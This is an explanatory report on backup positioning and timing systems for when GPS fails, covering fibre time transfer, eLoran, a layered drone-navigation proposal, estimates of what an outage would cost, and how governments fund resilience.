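Light takes about 500 microseconds to cross 100 kilometres of fibre. If the far clock is 3 microseconds fast, the outward message seems to take 503 microseconds and the reply 497, and half the difference is the clock's 3-microsecond error. The length of the fibre cancels out if it is the same in both directions. If the outward path is one kilometre longer, the result is wrong by 2.5 microseconds, which is too much for most phone networks. Engineers must therefore measure the route or use the same fibre both ways.

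In the EU tests, four companies transferred time over fibre with errors of 5 nanoseconds or less. Two kept the error below a tenth of a nanosecond, which is over 10,000 times more accurate than a phone mast needs. The Commission plans a "time backbone" that would connect Europe's national time laboratories, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Complementary Position, Navigation and Timing (C-PNT)*.

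Fibre can't be connected to a moving car, drone or ship, and a digger can cut it. It can still help vehicles indirectly by keeping the clocks in phone masts and other ground transmitters synchronised.

### Does the backup fail together with GPS?

The Denver TV station would fail this test. Its signal reached receivers without using satellite frequencies, but the transmitter took its time from a GPS and Galileo receiver. The researchers found that the TV time rose and fell with errors typical of single-frequency GPS receivers. They had considered independent sources but did not install one because of the cost. Washington's station has a caesium atomic clock as a backup, and Baltimore's takes its time from Washington's signal, so both can continue without satellites.

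Suppose a phone mast near Denver compares the time from GPS, television and fibre, and uses whichever two agree. If GPS time is wrong by 13 microseconds, as it was for some receivers in January 2016, the television time could be wrong by the same amount. The mast would then reject fibre, its only correct source, and be less reliable than if it had used fibre alone.

| Backup | Source of its own time | What it may share with GPS |
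|---|---|---|
| Low-orbit satellites | Atomic clocks on the ground or GPS receivers on board, depending on the system | Solar storms, nearby frequencies, launch company |
| eLoran | Atomic clocks at the stations, which need regular correction | Satellite time, if the corrections come from GPS |
| Television | GPS in Denver; a caesium clock backs it up in Washington | Satellite time, unless the station has another source |
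| Optical fibre | National time laboratories | Little, if the laboratories' clocks can run without satellites |

Iridium's frequencies are only about 3% higher than the main GPS frequency, so noise across a wide band could affect both. SpaceX launched Iridium's current satellites and several of the newest GPS satellites, but sharing a launch provider matters only if many satellites need replacing at once. The closeness of the frequencies matters more because jamming happens every day.

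Britain is trying to make eLoran's timing independent of GPS. Spatial Source's *UK to test alternative to GNSS timing signals* (2026) describes a trial link between the national timekeeper and the eLoran system through a communications satellite. A severe solar storm might interrupt the satellite link, but the eLoran stations could then continue on their own atomic clocks for some time.

To test whether a backup works without GPS, engineers should disconnect GPS at the transmitter as well as at the user's receiver, and leave it off for longer than the local clocks can keep accurate time. NextNav, a company in the EU programme, ran its ground beacons without satellites for 15 days before its tests. Most trials are less demanding. All the systems in the EU programme met the requirement to keep time within a microsecond for at least a day, but the Joint Research Centre notes limits on how long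 they could stay aligned with world time. Bonenberg and colleagues conclude that to keep time through an outage of more than two weeks, a backup needs clocks about as stable as the best caesium ones, or a permanent link to a national laboratory.

### Which backup suits which user?

| User | What it needs | Limits on weight and cost | Suitable backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | About 10 cm in its lane; perhaps 100 m to start matching its map | A few kilograms are acceptable | Authentication, with its own map and sensors |
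| Small drone | A few metres near the ground | Every gram shortens the flight | Authentication and camera-based positioning |
| Phone mast | Time within about 1 microsecond | Weight hardly matters, but there are thousands of sites | Fibre and a good local clock; television or low-orbit time |
| Ship | About 10 m near port; hundreds of metres in open sea | Large equipment is acceptable | An antenna array; eLoran near coasts; low-orbit signals at sea |

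A robotaxi uses its laser map to stay in its lane, so it mainly needs a rough starting position, which even television signals might provide. Authenticating satellite signals is a good first step because it needs little or no extra hardware and the car already has an internet connection.

Small drones have fewer choices. Britain paid £800,000 in November 2025 for miniature receivers and antennas that combine eLoran with satellite navigation, according to Find a Tender (2025). This equipment is specialised, and a delivery company cannot fit it for a few dollars. Drone operators may do better to plan for landing without satellite navigation than to wait for a light radio backup.

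Local beacons suit a mine, port or depot better than a city. In the EU tests, a system from the Australian company Locata tracked moving receivers to within 2 centimetres, while NextNav's was accurate to about 11 metres. The operator has to install and maintain the beacons, and Europe has no radio band reserved for them. But a mine that would otherwise stop all its driverless trucks when satellite signals fail could find them worth installing.

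### The Belfer Center's layered proposal

The US military is buying autonomous vehicles without a general requirement that they can navigate when GPS fails, according to *Navigating Without GPS*, a 2026 paper by Catherine Mignone of Harvard's Belfer Center. She lists programmes for cheap drones, uncrewed combat aircraft, undersea vehicles and army supply vehicles. She finds that their buyers may specify a sensor or an algorithm, but not how the complete vehicle should perform without GPS, and that each programme makes its own assumptions.

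Mignone proposes a "cascade" of four methods. A drone would start with camera matching and, if clouds hid the ground, switch to terrain heights, then to variations in the Earth's magnetic field, and finally to inertial navigation. She wants all relevant programmes to require these methods by fiscal year 2027. She also wants better magnetic maps and an open design that different suppliers can use.

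To illustrate the idea, she built a browser simulation of a 25-kilometre drone flight across Pratas Atoll in the South China Sea, with complete cloud cover. The cameras found no position at any of the 44 checkpoints. Terrain matching found the drone's position at 31 and magnetic matching at 10, so the drone got a new position at 93% of checkpoints, with a median error of 21 metres. It relied on inertial navigation at the other three.

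The simulation shows how the layers would hand over to each other, but it is weak evidence that they would work. Mignone says it is not a flight test and leaves out sensor noise and spoofing. She also says terrain matching works poorly over flat ground. Pratas is a low coral ring around a lagoon, yet terrain matching supplied three quarters of the positions there. The 21-metre error is also smaller than the typical errors she assumes for terrain matching (28 metres) and magnetic matching (95 metres).

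The layers may not fail independently. The simulation assumes that terrain matching succeeds about 78% of the time and magnetic matching 88%. If their failures were independent, both would fail at 0.22 × 0.12, or about 2.6%, of checkpoints. But on a long flight over flat sea with no good magnetic map, both could fail for the whole journey, and low cloud would block the cameras' view too.

Mignone also argues that low-orbit navigation satellites should not be the main answer, because an enemy who can destroy GPS satellites could attack these too. This objection is fair in a war between major powers but less convincing for everyday jamming, where the satellites are not under attack and their stronger signal helps. Her four methods supply position but not precise time, which a drone's radios may need.

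Her case for changing the procurement rules doesn't depend on these particular sensors. A buyer could state how far a vehicle may stray after ten minutes without satellites, over land and over water, and let the supplier choose the equipment. The military could then test the vehicle on a jamming range before buying the fleet. To meet her fiscal year 2027 deadline, programmes would have to write that requirement by the end of September 2027.

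## What an outage would cost and who pays to prevent it

Whether a backup for satellite navigation is worth its price depends on how likely an outage is, how much it would cost, and how much of that cost the backup would prevent. Published estimates of the cost vary widely. *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O’Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019), a study by the American research institute RTI, puts the loss to the US at about $1 billion a day. *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (Flytkjær and Sabri, 2023), written in 2021 using economic data from 2019, estimates that the UK would lose £1.42 billion in one day and £7.64 billion in seven. *The Hidden Load-Bearer* (Parolini, 2026), a position paper, argues that the US would lose $10–20 billion a day.

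| Estimate | Length of outage | Average loss per day | Share of daily GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| O’Connor and colleagues, US | 30 days | $1 billion | 2% |
| Flytkjær and Sabri, UK | 1 day | £1.42 billion | 23% |
| Flytkjær and Sabri, UK | 7 days | £1.09 billion | 18% |
| Parolini, US | "Major sustained outage" | $10–20 billion | 12–23% |

The last column shows each loss as a percentage of the country's approximate GDP in the year the estimate describes. By this measure, the British estimate is about ten times RTI's and close to Parolini's. The percentages are only a rough comparison, because the British study also includes losses that GDP leaves out, such as private drivers' time.

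### Why the estimates differ tenfold

The RTI researchers interviewed nearly 200 experts and compared using GPS with using whatever backup each industry already had. They assumed that the other satellite constellations would fail too. The US Commerce Department chose the 30-day duration, and nobody knows whether a real outage could last that long.

| Sector | US, 30 days | UK, 7 days |
|---|---|---|
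| Ships and ports | $10.4 billion | £1.50 billion |
| Phone networks | $9.8 billion | None |
| Road transport | $4.1 billion (commercial fleets) | £1.66 billion (all drivers) |
| Emergency services | No separate estimate | £3.53 billion |
| Farming | $15.1 billion extra in planting season | £0.22 billion |
| Finance | Negligible | None |

If the outage missed the planting season, the total US loss would be $30.3 billion (range $16–35 billion). Shipping and phone networks account for two thirds of that. In a slide summary of the study, O'Connor and Gallaher (2019) attribute $6.7 billion of the shipping loss to ports, where unloaded containers would pile up. In the UK, emergency services, roads and shipping account for 87.6% of the loss.

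Much of the gap comes from how the two studies treat roads. GPS saved American commercial fleets about $4.2 billion a month in 2017, mostly in labour and fuel. The RTI researchers subtracted a little for good driving habits that would continue without GPS and counted the rest as the loss. They left out deliveries that companies could no longer make, and say their figure is probably too low.

Flytkjær and Sabri also calculated the lost savings from road navigation, which came to only £76 million for the week. They added £1.52 billion for congestion, since a lost driver who slows down or takes a wrong turn also delays the traffic behind. They assumed that journeys in London would take 60% longer on the first day and 23% longer by the seventh, with smaller delays elsewhere, and valued each lost hour at £18.85 plus fuel. Including congestion makes the road loss 21 times larger. If all the assumed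 delays were half as long, the UK's total loss would fall by 10%.

Emergency services add even more to the British loss, because without satellite positions call handlers would need longer to find callers and dispatchers could not see which ambulance was closest. Leaving out both roads and emergency services reduces the loss to £350 million a day, or about 6% of daily GDP, which is still three times the American share. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from timing, because the British one-week average captures the worst days at the ports, while the American 30-day average includes their recovery.

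The American estimate for phone networks is higher than the British one. The British study expects a week-long outage to cause them no loss, because its 2017 edition found that they could run for five days without satellite signals. RNT Foundation's *$1.32B/day Damage w/o GNSS* (2017) explains that British networks then needed less precise time than American ones, but would need more precise time with 5G. The British estimate may therefore now be too low for phones, even if it is too high for roads.

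Parolini's estimate starts from the Texas blackout of February 2021, which cost an estimated $195 billion in a week, or $28 billion a day. He argues that a GPS outage would affect the whole country and nearly every critical industry, but he doesn't show how he gets from the Texas figure to his American figure of $10–20 billion. The comparison is weak because the blackout came during a severe freeze that burst pipes and left homes without heating, which losing GPS would not do. In his table, the direct loss to the whole world is $4–6 billion for one day, so most of his American figure must come from knock-on effects that he doesn't calculate.

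However, the true American figure is probably several billion dollars a day rather than $1 billion, although no published calculation supports a precise number. RNT Foundation's *RNTF Commentary* points out that the RTI study covers only ten sectors and leaves out defence. The foundation also argues that companies have sized their delivery fleets and survey crews on the assumption that GPS works, so they could not simply return to older methods.

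### How far driverless vehicles are counted

Robotaxis hardly appear in these estimates. Flytkjær and Sabri say that autonomous vehicles use satellite navigation but leave them out of the total because the UK had so few. The RTI calculation for commercial fleets assumes one driver per vehicle, working 10.6 hours a day.

Port operations account for £1.31 billion of the UK's seven-day loss, largely because automatic cranes would stop and have no substitute. Security and surveillance robots account for only £0.1 million in the study.

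Robotaxis' lost fares would add little to the RTI figure. If each of Waymo's 3,000 cars earned an assumed $300 a day, stopping them all would cost $0.9 million a day, less than a thousandth of that figure. Delays to other traffic, like those in San Francisco, could cost much more, though robotaxis may not have to stop at all. Delivery drones are more likely to stop, but a day's lost deliveries would also be a small part of the total unless drones became much more common.

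### A break-even example

The 2017 edition of the British study, as RNT Foundation quotes it, put the cost of a three-mast service of eLoran, the ground-based radio system, at about £50 million over 15 years. The service pays for itself if the chance of an outage during those 15 years is at least:

chance needed = cost / (loss × share of the loss prevented)

If eLoran prevented the whole loss from a one-day outage, the chance of such an outage would have to be at least 3.5% (50 / 1,424) for eLoran to break even. If it prevented a third of the loss, the chance would have to be at least about 11%.

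The cost needs updating because Britain now plans six stations. If that doubles the cost, it would be £100 million in 2017 prices, or perhaps £140 million today. Inflation has also raised the loss from an outage, so the table uses 2017 prices for both the cost and the loss.

| Cost and outage | Prevents all the loss | Prevents a third | Prevents a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 million, one day | 3.5% | 11% | 35% |
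| £100 million, one day | 7% | 21% | 70% |
| £100 million, seven days | 1.3% | 3.9% | 13% |

The estimate that eLoran would prevent a third of the loss may be optimistic. Ordinary phones have no eLoran receiver, so it would not directly help call handlers find people who phone for an ambulance. It is also not accurate enough for an automatic crane. It could help ambulances, ships and phone masts if they had receivers. Flytkjær and Sabri estimate that a mix of suitable backups could prevent almost half of the loss from a seven-day outage.

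The likelihood of an outage is even less certain. Flytkjær and Sabri give a 4% chance per year of a "great" solar storm and a 0.7% chance of one as strong as the Carrington Event of 1859, the strongest on record. Over 15 years, the chances of at least one such storm are about 46% and 10%. Assuming every Carrington-class storm stopped satellite navigation for a week, the six-station service would pay for itself if it prevented a third of the loss, but not if it prevented only a tenth. Such a storm might also cut the power supply, in which case a navigation backup would save less.

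The sum also leaves out the cost of receivers, which users would have to buy because the £50 million is for the masts. It does not account for money spent now being worth more than the same amount saved in ten years. It also omits the benefit of a backup during local jamming. Flytkjær and Sabri estimate that a day of jamming at the port of Dover could leave more than 850 lorries in a queue over 10 kilometres long and cost up to £334 million. That is the full value of a day's trade through the port, which is an upper limit because most delayed goods would eventually arrive. A day of false signals on the motorway near Heathrow would cost only about £1.3 million.

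### An American insurance policy

NextNav (2024), a company that wants to build a ground-based backup in the US, hired economists at the Brattle Group, a consultancy, to make a similar calculation. They put the national loss from an outage at $1.6 billion for one day, $12.2 billion for seven days and $58.2 billion for 30. They estimated that NextNav's system would prevent $663 million, $6.0 billion and $31.9 billion of these losses, respectively. Brattle treated the backup as insurance and valued 20 years of cover at $10.8 billion.

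The value depends on the assumed odds. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), in a letter with other groups that oppose NextNav's plan, notes that Brattle assumed a 28% chance each year of a one-day national outage, 4% for seven days and 0.7% for 30. With those odds, the expected saving is:

0.28 × $663 million + 0.04 × $6.0 billion + 0.007 × $31.9 billion = about $650 million a year

The odds come from a study that does not mention GPS and covers only how often solar storms of different strengths occur. According to the Chamber, they imply about six one-day national outages in the past 25 years, but there were none, and the strong storm of May 2024 did not cause one either. Removing the one-day outages lowers the expected saving by 29%, to about $460 million, but the odds of the longer outages are just as speculative.

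The Chamber also lists costs that Brattle left out, such as adding the new system to hundreds of millions of devices. It notes that NextNav's system would run on 5G networks, which use GPS for time, so the system and GPS could fail together.

NextNav (2025) says its plan would come "at no cost to taxpayers". The company would instead receive the right to use part of the radio spectrum for 5G. Road toll systems, railway tags and utility meters already use those frequencies, and their owners fear interference. NextNav says a later report shows no cost to unlicensed users and very little to toll operators. Even if the government spends no money, it would be giving NextNav rights to spectrum that other companies could use.

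### Why markets provide too few backups

GPS is free, so a company that sells a backup has to charge for something customers already get for nothing almost every day of the year. Its customers would also pay the full price but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a phone company can buy a backup for £2 million and has a 5% chance of needing it. An outage would cost the company £10 million and everyone else £90 million.

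expected saving for the company = 0.05 × £10 million = £0.5 million

expected saving for everyone = 0.05 × £100 million = £5 million

The company would lose money on the backup, although the country would gain £3 million. Robotaxi companies have the same problem. When their cars stop, the companies lose fares, but they don't compensate drivers stuck behind the cars for their lost time.

A broadcast signal also has a free-rider problem. Once one company has paid for an eLoran station, its competitors can use the signal too unless the owner encrypts it, so each company may wait for another to pay. Serving one more user also costs nothing extra, so charging a price that keeps some users out is wasteful.

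Because long outages are rare, insurers do little to encourage companies to buy backups. Parolini says that ship and aircraft insurers have not included a GPS outage in their standard models because they have no past claims to base a price on. A shipping company with a good backup therefore gets no discount for it. Managers also find the risk easy to ignore after three decades without a major outage.

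GPS has displaced older backups. The RTI study found that GPS had brought shipping almost no extra benefit since the 1980s, because ships could have used the Loran radio system instead. But the US switched Loran off in 2010, so losing GPS would now cost the maritime sector more than $10 billion in a month.

### What governments have built

The National Timing Resilience and Security Act of December 2018 required the US transport department to set up a land-based backup source of time within two years and keep it running for at least 20. The requirement applied only if Congress provided the money. Congress never provided enough, and the backup was not built.

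In February 2020, President Trump issued an executive order directing agencies to help critical industries depend less on satellite position and time. In response, NIST, the US standards institute, issued voluntary guidance for companies. The transport department tested 11 companies' systems that year and found that none suited every user. In 2024 it awarded about $7 million to nine companies for further work. The government spent roughly 900 times as much on OCX, the cancelled GPS control software. In March 2026, Parolini said American efforts to develop a ground-based alternative had stalled.

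| | Main approach | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| US | A law without enough money; voluntary guidance | Aviation beacons, but no national source of backup time |
| UK | Publicly funded eLoran | One station, for time only; six planned |
| EU | Its own satellites, tests of commercial systems, a planned fibre network | Galileo and its authentication service; no Europe-wide ground backup |
| China | State-built radio and fibre systems | Ground-based backup in service |

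The UK government published the London Economics study in October 2023 with its first recommendations for backups, and has since chosen eLoran. The EU has done more to strengthen satellite navigation itself. Since 2022 it has required new smartphones to use Galileo when locating emergency callers, which helps if GPS fails but not if somebody jams both.

According to Parolini, China and Russia have both deployed ground-based backups. China's include Loran-type radio stations and time signals sent through optical fibre. China is therefore ahead of the US and Europe in transmitters, but these help only users whose equipment can switch to them.

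### Mandates, subsidies or voluntary standards?

Mandates make the companies that depend on satellites pay for their own backups. Finance is the best evidence that this can work. EU rules strictly limit clock errors in high-frequency trading, and Flytkjær and Sabri expect a seven-day outage to cause no loss in finance because traders and exchanges have good local clocks. The RTI study also found a negligible loss in the US, where the rules are much looser, so traders' own interest in accurate clocks probably explains part of the result.

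The cost of equipping every phone mast would be much harder to justify. Parolini wants companies in telecoms, finance, energy and transport to be able to run for 30 days without satellites. Replacing the 350,000 to a million GPS clocks in American phone networks would cost $0.7–2 billion, assuming $2,000 each, and customers would eventually pay for it through their bills. Even rubidium clocks might keep accurate enough time for only about three days without satellites, so a cheaper rule could require most masts to run for three days and the sites that supply time to the others to run for 30.

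Subsidies suit shared signals such as eLoran better, because one station can serve everyone within range. Taxpayers then pay for a benefit spread across the whole economy. The main weakness is that public funding can stop, as it did for Loran. The government may also build a signal that few people use. If ambulances and phone masts have no receivers, a £100 million system prevents almost none of the harm from an outage. Governments can reduce this risk by buying receivers for the emergency services when they build the stations.

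Voluntary standards cost the least, let engineers choose the right equipment for each use, and allow for improvements that nobody planned. Between the two British studies, better backups reduced the estimated loss by £1.17 billion, partly because drivers had switched to phones that can also find their position from Wi-Fi and phone masts. But growing use of satellite navigation increased the estimated loss by the same amount.

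The three approaches work best for different parts of the problem. A government can pay for the shared signal and require backups at organizations whose failure would mostly harm other people, such as phone networks and ambulance services. A mine that would lose only its own production can decide for itself whether to buy a backup. Regulators could require robotaxis and drones to be able to stop safely without satellites, but let operators decide whether to pay for the equipment to keep going.
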